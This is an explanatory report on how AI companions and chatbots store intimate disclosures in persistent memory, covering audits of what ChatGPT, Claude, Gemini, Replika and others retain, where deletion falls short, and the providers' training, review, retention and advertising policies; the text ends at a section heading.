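# Governing persistent memory in AI companions that receive intimate disclosures

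## What is persistent memory in an AI companion, and how does it work?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship or for emotional support. Some companies sell systems for that purpose, such as Replika, an app built around a single chatbot friend or partner. Many people also use general chatbots this way, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Persistent memory is any mechanism that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, so that someone who mentions a miscarriage in March does not have to explain it again in June.

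People tell AI companions about illness, sex, grief and thoughts of suicide, so it matters what happens to those disclosures. A disclosure tends to end up as several copies in separate stores, and the commands for deleting and forgetting each affect only some of them. The word "memory" is misleading because it suggests a single place where a fact is either kept or lost.

### The model itself keeps nothing

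A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are fixed during training and do not change when someone chats with the model. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that even within one conversation, the application has to send the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. When the user starts a new chat, the model receives nothing from the last one unless the application has stored some text and adds it to the new chat.

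Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle stored memories, write the arrangement down formally. For a user $u$, the application holds a set of short statements $M_u = \{m_1, \ldots, m_n\}$. When the user types a new query $q$, the application builds a prompt

$$p = [M_u \parallel q]$$

where $\parallel$ means joining one piece of text to another. The model then produces its answer from $p$. Its parameters are the same for every user, and whatever is personal sits in $M_u$.

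An application can make a companion seem to have forgotten a disclosure without erasing it, by leaving it out of the next prompt. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI systems with lasting state, describes deletion in such systems as an edit to retrieval and not an erasure. It also warns that a deleted record can survive in material that the system derived from it. However, as Loomba and Leong note, applications usually save information in something like an ordinary database, where a provider can find, correct or erase an entry. That is much harder to do with a fact that the model absorbed into its parameters during training.

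### How the text gets written and retrieved

Models overlook material in the middle of long inputs, so an application has to select what to send from everything a user has typed. Current products combine three methods of doing this.

The simplest kind is the saved memory, a short entry about the user that the application stores apart from the chat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) traced how ChatGPT wrote such entries, using data that 80 users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. The model called a tool named "bio" and passed it a sentence to store. Users can ask for something to be saved, but 96% of the 2,050 entries in the study began without an explicit request. Claude similarly saves individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works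 everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Replika also writes memories automatically and lets users add their own. It advises them to leave the system alone where possible and to delete memories "only when necessary", because deletion may impair recall.

Another method is to search the old chats themselves. On Claude's paid plans, a user can ask what they and Claude discussed about a subject, and the app looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Such searches often use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so a question about "mood stabilisers" can find a chat that mentioned only lithium. With this method there may be no separate memory entry for the user to inspect, because the stored chat log serves as the memory.

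The third method is a summary that the system rewrites in the background. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes "improved memory", which continually updates a broad summary of the user's circumstances from past chats and, on some plans, from files and connected apps such as Gmail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says the process is called "dreaming" and cites OpenAI's own figure for factual recall, 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier. Gemini generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls personalised insights from past chats, and offers a memory summary that the user can edit.

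When a system rewrites memories in the background, it starts to infer information as well as store it. The result is a derived profile, a set of facts or traits that the system has concluded and the user may never have stated. These inferences can introduce errors that a transcript would not contain. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks about sponge cake for a friend, which leads the system to conclude that the user no longer has the allergy. Similarly, if a woman writes about her brother's psychiatric medication, the system could wrongly record a diagnosis for her. She might not find out, because the summary that OpenAI shows users is a high-level view that can omit details ChatGPT still uses.

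### What happens to one sentence

A user might tell a companion, "I stopped taking my lithium." Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, so the user has disclosed a probable diagnosis, a prescription and a decision that a psychiatrist would want to know about quickly.

When a user mentions having bipolar disorder, the application writes the message to the chat log. Whether it also writes a saved memory depends on the product. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it, and Google takes a similar position on Gemini. Claude does not store health topics by default. The first time the app does not save one for this reason, it shows a notice offering to turn this storage on. A user who accepts gets an alert each time the app saves such a topic. A background process may also add the disclosure to a derived profile, perhaps as "has bipolar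 disorder". If the product searches old chats, its index will hold a pointer to the message.

Some copies are made for reasons other than personalisation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. They are a form of safety flag, a mark that a system records when it detects danger in a user's messages. The lithium sentence might not produce one by itself, but it plausibly would if the user then asked how many tablets are dangerous. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers. Providers may also copy chats into training sets for future models, and their backups hold older versions of everything. If the user asks for a calendar reminder to ring the psychiatrist about the lithium, the calendar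 has a copy too.

| Copy | Deleting the chat | Deleting the memory, or "forget" | Using a temporary chat from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Reaches it; ChatGPT allows up to 30 days, longer for legal or security reasons | Leaves it | Stays out of the history, but ChatGPT and Claude may hold a copy for 30 days and Gemini for 72 hours |
| Saved memory | Leaves it on ChatGPT and Claude | Reaches it; ChatGPT may log the deleted entry for 30 days | No entry |
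| Derived profile | Ends its use on Gemini; may leave it on ChatGPT | Reaches it, but surviving chats can supply it again | No update |
| Search index | Should take the message out of search | Leaves it | No entry |
| Safety flag | Unstated; ChatGPT's notes lapse after a "limited time" | Leaves it | Earlier notes still apply |
| Reviewer's sample | Leaves it on Gemini, for up to three years | Leaves it | No sampling for product improvement; safety review remains possible |
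| Training set | Leaves it on ChatGPT after de-identification | Leaves it | No training use, unless the user later saves the chat |
| Backup | Reaches it late; ChatGPT's can hold deleted files for 30 more days | Unstated | Unstated |
| Linked service | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves anything already sent |

Deleting a chat on ChatGPT or Claude does not delete a memory saved from it, although that is probably what most people would try. Claude's older design, which an August 2026 version of the same Anthropic page still described for some business customers, rewrote a single summary every 24 hours and dropped anything that came from a deleted conversation. Anthropic's newer topic files are easier to read and correct, but users now have to delete both the chat and the saved memory.

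Conversely, deleting only the memory leaves the chat in place. If a user clears ChatGPT's memory, switches the feature off and later switches it back on, the system may derive the same fact again from the old transcript. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but erases none of these. Files saved to the file library remain after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so a user who saved a photograph of the prescription label there would have to delete it separately.

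A temporary chat (Claude's version is the incognito chat) prevents more copies than any later deletion can remove. But the user must choose it before the first message, and people do not always know at the start of a conversation what they will confess. Some details also surprise people. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can still read existing memories unless the user picks the unpersonalised setting, and that saving the chat turns it into a regular one. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* distinguishes incognito mode from a chat with memory switched off, which writes no memory but stays in the history, where a later search can still find the lithium sentence.

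Some copies are not affected by any of the three commands. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting a chat later does not remove the reviewers' copy. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* similarly says that, for users who allow training, deletion does not extend to conversations the company has already de-identified. Removing the link to the user protects privacy in one respect but also ends the user's control over the copy. Linked services keep what they have received under their own policies. Google's *Make the switch* announced that Gemini accepts a ZIP file of chat history from rival apps, so users can now also copy their whole record to a second provider, where it is unaffected by anything they delete at the first.

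Replika's *Can I delete my conversations* says that deleting the whole account erases everything, and directs users who want to remove only certain details to the memory section. The company says its memory works without "a permanent record of your conversations". But Replika's *How do I delete my account* lists chat history among the things that account deletion removes, so a log evidently exists until then.

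### Retention, access and secondary use

A rule could regulate retention, access and secondary use separately, though discussions of chatbot privacy often conflate them. Retention is how long a given copy of a disclosure exists. Access is who can read it, such as the model in a later chat, the provider's staff, an employer's administrator or a court. Secondary use is any use of the disclosure beyond answering the user, such as training, advertising or sale.

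Existing products handle retention, access and secondary use separately. If someone writes the lithium sentence in an incognito chat on her employer's Claude account, Anthropic does not train on the chat and by default keeps it for 30 days, but the owner of the business account can export it during that time. A shorter retention limit would only give the owner less time to do so. When Gemini chats are reviewed, Google cuts their link to the account, so fewer people can tie the words to a person, but it keeps the chats for years and uses them to improve its products. The training switch in ChatGPT governs only secondary use, and OpenAI points out that turning it off deletes no saved chats. A law that only required deletion after 30 days would let a provider use the sentence however it liked until then.

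OpenAI's safety summaries suggest that a provider can combine limits on retention, storage and use. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time, stores them separately from general memory and consults them only when there is a serious safety concern. These are the company's own assurances, and it does not specify the time limit.

### Contextual integrity

A retention limit can be a number of days, but deciding which access and which uses are wrong requires a theory. Much of the research on privacy failures in language models builds on contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether information is private depends on the social setting. Each setting has norms about who may share what with whom, and on what terms, and a breach occurs when information leaves the setting whose norms governed its disclosure. If a patient tells her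 psychiatrist that she has stopped taking lithium, the psychiatrist may tell the colleague who takes over her care. If he tells her employer, he breaches her privacy, even though he shares the same information and nobody stole it.

Persistent memory can carry information from one part of a user's life into another without any outsider being involved. The user who mentioned lithium at midnight might ask the same app for help with a job application two weeks later and get a draft that alludes to managing a health condition. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one area of life were irrelevant to a question about another, and the median model used those memories inappropriately in 53% of them. That figure overstates the everyday risk because the researchers searched for combinations likely to cause the error. They also distinguish this error from a privacy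 violation, since the user sees only her own information, but she may well send the draft to an employer with the allusion still in it.

Providers can stop information shared in one setting from being used in another. ChatGPT has a project-only memory that neither draws on outside chats nor feeds them, and Anthropic designed Claude to save nothing from a chat in which it has used the customer's linked financial accounts. It is harder to say which setting a companion belongs to, because companies market companions as friends, users confide in them as they might in a therapist, and the terms are those of consumer software. OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to enter patients' health information while using improved memory, because the feature falls outside the contract that US health privacy rules require. A nurse should therefore not type that a patient has stopped taking lithium while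 the feature is on, but the patient can type the same thing at home on her own account, and ChatGPT may remember it.

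## What do these systems end up remembering about people?

Outside researchers cannot access OpenAI's servers, so Dash and colleagues studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users. The donors had obtained it under the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each had used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it.

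ChatGPT wrote the study's 2,050 saved memories during 1,058 conversations. Fifteen of the 80 people had no saved memories. In the conversations that produced memories, roughly one message in eleven led to an entry. The finding that 96% of entries began without a request comes from a keyword search. The researchers searched the message behind each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases. This method will miss some requests, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the result substantially.

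### What the memories contained

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every entry. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data, the kinds that EU law protects most strictly, in 7%. Health was the most common subject in that 7%. Because entries accumulate, 54% of participants had at least one that held special-category data, and 35% had at least one that held health data. These must be percentages of the 65 participants who had any memories, not of all 80, because the study also reports personal data for 91% of participants, and only 81% of the 80 had any memories. So about 23 people had health information stored.

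The team also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Almost three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which the study defines to include ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded an emotion. But some would strike most people as intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Loneliness is not clearly one of the GDPR's special categories, so a rule covering only those categories could miss it.

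Most entries reflected what the user had typed. GPT-4o compared them with each user's full history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The study's headline figure of 84% measures overlap in wording, which is an easier test.

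All these percentages are rough. Two authors labelled 100 entries by hand for personal and special-category data. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the true share of special-category entries could be well above or below 7%. Agreement on the psychological labels was much higher, at 93%. The participants were also unusual in that 73% were men, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and all were willing to hand over their transcripts, which people with the most sensitive histories may not be willing to do. The study counted entries as ChatGPT wrote them, so it cannot show which ones users later deleted.

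### What OpenAI said it would store

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said the company was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) dates this pledge to February 2024, when the company first announced the memory feature. OpenAI's documentation is now inconsistent. Its main memory page carries a warning about sensitive information, but *Your Year with ChatGPT* still describes ChatGPT as trained not to remember health details proactively.

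The findings of Dash and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the stricter version. If 7% of the entries held special-category data, that is about 140 entries, but there were only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved dozens of such entries without being asked. The steering may still have had an effect, since a model without it might have saved far more, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that comparison.

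### Health in 179,057 conversations

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, applied a similar method to a much larger set of donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. People recruited through the crowdworking site Clickworker uploaded their full histories in February 2026. The final sample had 1,057 users and 179,057 conversations. After software removed names and other identifiers, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, assigned each conversation a type of health information and a privacy risk score from 1 to 5.

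The model labeled 21% of conversations as containing personal health information and 3.6% as high or extreme risk. The researchers then applied the same labels to 7,051 memory records from 766 of the users, and 41% were labeled as containing health information. More than 95% of the records were created without an explicit request, which is consistent with the smaller study.

Zaman and Hoque's figures do not support their conclusion that ChatGPT selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. The table breaks down the health disclosures by type.

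| Main type of health information | Share of health conversations | Share of health memories |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation, given as medical context | about 40% | 62% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and supplements | about 25% | 17% |
| Symptoms and physical state | 16% | 4% |
| Named hospital, clinic or doctor | 9% | 6% |
| Stigmatised condition, such as mental illness, HIV or addiction | 8% | 5% |
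| Record numbers and other direct identifiers | 2% | 2% |
| Living conditions that affect health | under 1% | 3% |

Symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the memories than of the chats, and the proportion at high or extreme risk was 3.6% in both. The 41% figure also overstates how much medical information the memories held, since most of those records contained nothing more sensitive than an age, a gender or a job. Llama rated 82% of all the memory records as carrying no risk, so it must have given that rating to at least 1,600 of the records it put in a health category. Counting only symptoms, stigmatised conditions, named places of care and direct identifiers leaves 515 records, about 7% of the total.

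Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers instructed the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise. Someone who asked about lithium on a brother's behalf, without mentioning him, would count as a patient.

The study's examples show how a memory can be stored without a date. One entry, altered to protect the user, records that the person "experiences a persistent dry cough", and it would stay in the present tense after the cough had cleared up. The study does not count how often this happens.

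In the blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which appears to draw on the same donations, Garimella counted 12,112 separate entries from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled about 65% of them mundane, such as a coding project or a liking for short answers. It labelled 84 entries, from 46 users, highly sensitive. One entry listed six psychiatric drugs, most with their doses. More than a quarter of the users had entries that identified somebody else, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner, and there were 703 of these in total. A person who talks to a companion about a divorce also discloses facts about the spouse, who has no memory page to check. Garimella presents the analysis as a quick first pass and checked few of the labels by hand.

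### Stored details that users cannot see

Donated data may not support another audit of this kind. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the file that users can export no longer included memory entries by September 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes the staged rollout of "dreaming" in 2026. Both audits therefore describe the older saved memories, not the derived profile that many users now have.

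Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, avoided this problem by inventing two people, each with 83 personal details ranging from age to self-harm. In June and July 2026 they had these people chat with the free versions of five products, mentioning the details during ordinary tasks without asking the products to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats but left the memory in place, inspected whatever memory page the product offered and asked the product about each detail. In a further test they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

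| Product | Details stored | Details visible on the memory page | Direct questions that still drew out a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | about 59%, inferred from the published average | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

ChatGPT retained 91% of the health details. Claude kept the fewest details overall but kept every financial one. On average, asking about each detail by name revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page did. A user therefore can't rely on that page to show everything alarming that the product has stored.

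The deletion results are harder to interpret. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so after 48 hours some of ChatGPT's answers may have come from data not yet erased. The same delay could explain part of the gap between what ChatGPT stored and what it showed, because the researchers had deleted the chats before asking. Also, the invented users made 83 disclosures in about 13 conversations, which few real people would do. The audit is good evidence of what a product can retain from a known input, but not of how much it holds about a typical user.

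### Why people disclose, and what they expect

None of these audits can show why people tell chatbots such things. Zaman and Hoque write that users expect a health question to stay within one chat, but their survey collected only age, gender and country.

One common explanation is that people feel a machine will not judge them. Experiments can test whether what people say depends on the listener. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) analysed recordings from three laboratory experiments, in which 26, 27 and 61 people answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. Every participant spoke to all three, so a difference in what they said to each cannot come from some people being more open than others. But they answered only one or two set questions per listener, in a soundproof room, which is very different from confiding in the same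 companion every night for a year.

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Many valued a listener that was always available, and one said "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Many also disclosed more over time, partly because the companion's memory encouraged them to. This fits social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people share more subjects and more intimate ones. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people share information with a personalised model over time, starts from the same theory. By encouraging people to disclose more, memory may also increase how much these systems have to remember about them.

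AI companions also sometimes encourage users to disclose personal details, as Ma, He and colleagues (2026) found when they interviewed 17 people who had had AI partners for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*. Some candidates for the study consulted their AI partner about taking part, and several then declined, which made recruitment harder. Such studies may therefore be missing some of the most attached users.

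People are often wrong about what chatbots remember. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), another interview study, a substantial group of participants thought a chatbot remembered things only within a single conversation. Someone who believes this may open a new chat and assume that nothing from the last one carries over.

Others know that a company holds the data but don't think about it while typing. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that a disclosure has two recipients, the assistant in the conversation and the company behind it. Six participants thought mainly of the assistant and disclosed more easily to it than to people, while three thought mainly of the company and disclosed less. This would help explain how people can distrust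 AI companies and still confide in their products.

Users may not think about the company behind a companion until after they have confided in it. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts from 79 communities over a year. It found that people came to regard their chats as something like a diary, and then worried about who could read them. One user discovered that a companion had saved material about her social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. She told it that deleting everything would be better, found its reply unsympathetic and closed her account. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy", "memory" and "delete data", so the sample consists largely of people who had concerns. The posts show what upsets users but not how many are upset, and a complaint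 that deletion failed does not establish what the platform kept.

Seven of the 12 participants in the disability study welcomed being remembered. Memory makes the product more accessible to a person who types slowly or is tired of explaining that she can't see the screen. Several participants also limited what they disclosed by stating a need and leaving out the diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never named the condition, because it hadn't seemed necessary.

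However, the same participants described assistants bringing up stored facts where they did not apply. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Whenever it recommends a glass of water before bed, it now adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past the reminder.

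## What do providers allow themselves to do with conversations and memories?

Three studies have compared the documents in which providers set out what they may do with users' chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examines the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, the Chinese service DeepSeek and xAI's Grok, all collected in February 2026. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the documents of six products that offer romantic AI partners, three Western and three Chinese.

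These studies show what companies permit themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. A company might never use a right it reserves in its policy, or it might protect users in ways the policy doesn't mention. For instance, King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive details from chats before training, but the other companies may do so too. Policies also change quickly, so the table includes a date for each entry.

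| Service | Training on chats | Human review | Advertising | Linked services | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default; opting out keeps chat history (Feb 2026) | Staff and contractors (Feb 2026) | On the Free and Go plans (Aug 2026) | Search and shopping partners, if the user shares with them (Aug 2026) | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons (Aug 2026) |
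| Gemini | On while the history setting is on (Feb 2026) | Yes, with a prominent warning (Feb 2026) | None (Feb 2026) | Maps, Gmail, YouTube and others (Feb 2026) | 18 months by default (May 2025); reviewed chats up to 3 years (Feb 2026) |
| Claude | On by default; users can opt out (Feb 2026) | For safety, and for improvement depending on settings (Feb 2026) | None (Feb 2026) | Mostly standalone (Feb 2026) | Deleted chats up to 30 days; flagged chats 2 years; safety scores 7 years (Feb 2026) |
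| Grok | On by default; users can opt out (Feb 2026) | Authorised staff (Feb 2026) | None disclosed in the chat (Feb 2026) | X may pass chats to xAI (Feb 2026) | Deleted chats about 30 days, with exceptions (Feb 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Allowed; the way to opt out is unclear (Feb 2026) | Authorised staff (Feb 2026) | None disclosed (Feb 2026) | Unclear (Feb 2026) | No clear period for reviewed chats (Feb 2026) |
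| Meta AI | On by default; no clear way to opt out (May 2025) | Contract workers read some chats (2025) | Chats help select ads, except on some topics (Aug 2026) | Meta's other services (Aug 2026) | As long as Meta needs the data (May 2025) |

All five companies in Christakis's study make some promise not to sell personal data, but these promises do not rule out any of the practices in the table.

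### How an opt-out from training can fail

Providers generally train on consumers' chats unless the user objects, whereas business customers usually get the opposite default. An employee who asks a chatbot about a contract at work may therefore have more protection than when she confides in one at home. King and colleagues link the use of consumers' chats to a shortage of new text, since developers have already scraped as much of the English-language web as they can. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 US adults, cited by Christakis, fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information for training, and 45% thought chatbot companies should never store it.

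A model may later repeat what it learned in training. Researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. But a private chat is much harder to extract than a famous novel, because the researchers could prompt the model with a known passage, and a stranger looking for someone's confessions would usually have no text to start from. Christakis acknowledges that few cases have been documented of a mainstream chatbot leaking an identifiable private chat in this way. For most users, the more immediate effect of allowing training is probably that the company keeps more copies of their chats for longer.

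All five services state that users can refuse training, but if a user who has opted out on ChatGPT or Grok rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. A woman who spends an hour writing about why she stopped taking lithium could make all of it available for training by tapping the thumbs-up on a kind reply. A company needs some context to interpret a rating, but few users would guess that a rating covers everything before it. xAI explains this on a help page, not beside the opt-out.

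When Claude users choose whether Anthropic may train on their conversations, they also choose how long it keeps them. Anthropic keeps data in its back-end systems for 30 days if the user refuses training and for up to five years if she allows it. Since September 2025 the setting has been on by default, so people who never change it get the longer period. Reopening an old chat brings it under the current setting. Deleted conversations are not kept for the five years, but a user who values being remembered has a reason not to delete anything.

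Google's "Keep Activity" switch both saves a user's Gemini chats and allows Google to train on them. A user who turns it off loses ordinary chat history and, outside the European Economic Area and the UK, the personalisation that relies on saved chats. Under the February 2026 rules, users outside those regions who wanted Gemini to remember past chats therefore had to let Google train on them. Tying memory to training isn't technically necessary, since ChatGPT keeps a user's history when she turns training off.

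An opt-out applies only to future training and cannot remove what a model has already learned. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to improve those systems even if the user has opted out.

### What people may read, and what survives deletion

All five companies let people read some chats, for reasons that include investigating misuse, providing support and improving the product. Users typically can't find out whether anyone has read theirs. Google is the most candid about this and tells Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". That advice is useful for routine requests, but someone in distress is unlikely to follow it.

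Anthropic, like Google, cuts the link between a chat and the user's account before review. This gives limited protection, because a long personal story often identifies the person telling it. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing Meta AI chats. The workers said they regularly saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user from material the workers shared. There is little other evidence here about what happens in practice.

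Google may keep reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years after the user's own copy is gone. Anthropic may keep chats for up to two years if they are flagged by its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort messages by risk. It may keep the scores those classifiers assign for up to seven years. A chat flagged in December 2026 could therefore remain until late 2028, and its score until late 2033. The score records that something in the conversation raised concern, but does not contain the conversation itself.

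Anthropic's reason for the longer period is to monitor whether a classifier is triggered more or less often over time. But tracking an overall rate would not seem to require linking scores to particular people, so it matters whether Anthropic keeps that link. It is also unclear whether flagged content would include disclosures of suicidal thoughts or only messages that break Anthropic's rules.

OpenAI gives no fixed maximum for how long it keeps the equivalent material. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) allows it to keep data after deletion to deal with fraud and abuse, maintain security, or comply with the law.

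### Romantic apps offer fewer choices

Zhan and colleagues found that apps built for intimacy give users less control over training than general chatbots do. All six companion products may train on what users say, but only three let users refuse, and one of those is Ani, a character within Grok.

| Product | Way to refuse training | Who may read chats | Privacy policy examined |
|---|---|---|---|
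| Replika | None | Authorised staff | In force in late 2025 |
| Nomi | None | Authorised staff | April 2023 |
| Grok's Ani | A setting | Authorised staff | July 2025 |
| Maoxiang | A setting or a request | Outside content reviewers | December 2025 |
| Zhumengdao | A request to the company | Reviewers it does not describe | June 2025 |
| Xingye | None | Reviewers it does not describe | November 2025 |

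Replika and Maoxiang say they may use data for marketing. Grok's main policy rules this out, and most of the other policies do not mention it, so users cannot tell whether it happens. Promises about deletion also vary. Nomi promises to delete data immediately and irrecoverably, while Replika gives detailed retention periods for different kinds of data but no deadline for carrying out a deletion.

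The terms of service can allow more than the privacy policies do. Replika's terms require users to grant a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to their content, and Nomi's cover the use of user content in a sale of the business. Grok's terms allow xAI to share content for "any purpose", which conflicts with its privacy policy. Zhan and colleagues argue that such licences nullify the training opt-outs. This seems too strong, because a licence permits a use without requiring it, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. But a user who reads both documents still can't tell which one the company would rely on.

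Zhan and colleagues make a better argument about timing. Users accept the terms when they sign up, before they have any attachment to the companion. As the attachment grows they tend to disclose more, but the company still relies on that original consent. A user who signed up to try a game could be describing childhood abuse a year later under the same terms. She can stop then, but she can't withdraw what the company has already used for training.

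The study did not compare romantic apps with general chatbots, and its researchers acknowledge that broad licences are common elsewhere. The two kinds of service differ more clearly on opt-outs. Every general service that Christakis examined claims to offer one, but Zhan and colleagues found none in the documents they read for Replika and Nomi.

### Where linked services take the data

Providers have to share some chats with outside firms, such as those that host their servers. In Europe, the GDPR requires these firms to follow the provider's instructions, so the provider's rules still govern the data. A linked service, however, may use what it receives for its own purposes under its own policy. For example, when Gemini passes a request to Google Maps or Gmail, the user has to know both Gemini's rules and those of the other service.

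Google acknowledges that data passing between Gemini and connected apps may concern race, religion or health, and that it uses this data to create "personal insights" about users and the people in their lives. Christakis notes that some of these connections work automatically. Grok is similarly hard to separate from the social network X, which may share users' Grok conversations with xAI. The applicable policy depends on whether the person opened Grok inside X or in its own app.

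Providers can also train their models on data from their other products. King and colleagues found that Microsoft used data from its search engine Bing and its news site MSN, and that Meta used posts and photos, though not private messages. A companion's provider may therefore know things about a user that she never told the companion.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. Adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan may see them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024. The company says ads pay for wider access to an expensive product. Christakis reports that it lost close to $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of its users paid. Users can avoid ads by subscribing to a more expensive plan or accepting a free version with fewer messages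 and tools.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company selects ads. It always considers the current conversation. If the user has personalisation on, it may also draw on past chats, memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden. In the US test, personalisation was on by default. A user can switch off the use of past chats and memory separately, or switch off all personalisation, but the current chat will still influence the ads. She can also delete her advertising data, which OpenAI removes within 30 days.

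By contrast, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires the user's consent for personalised ads. Without it, OpenAI selects ads using the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.

OpenAI says advertisers never see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. However, OpenAI may receive data from advertisers, including what a user has bought. *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (PPC Land) notes that the policy does not specify which kinds of purchase this covers.

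OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, rules out ads in conversations that involve a sensitive health condition, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or a suicide crisis. The list is fairly broad and also includes unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT itself, which is unusual and directly relevant to companions. But a passing reference to one of these subjects does not necessarily keep ads out of a conversation.

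These exclusions govern where an ad may appear, but not which memories may help select an ad shown elsewhere. Suppose a user spends an evening telling ChatGPT how lonely she has been since her husband left. OpenAI's rules should keep ads out of that conversation, but an ad may appear the next day when she asks for a recipe. If personalisation is on, the system may use past chats and memory to choose that ad, and OpenAI's help page does not exclude sensitive chats or memories. Christakis likewise found no clear commitment to keep sensitive data out of ad profiling.

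OpenAI's US privacy policy states that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. That may protect information about a diagnosis, but it is less clear that it protects information about a divorce. California's legal definition of sensitive data, for example, includes health and sex life but does not mention loneliness or divorce.

Memory could also affect ads indirectly. When OpenAI selects personalised ads, it counts ChatGPT's personalised replies as part of the current chat. If ChatGPT remembers a user's separation and suggests a recipe "now that you're cooking for one", that phrase becomes part of the chat, even if the user has told OpenAI not to use memory for ads. There is no evidence that the system selects ads based on such phrases, but OpenAI's written rules do not rule it out.

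### Meta and the companies without ads

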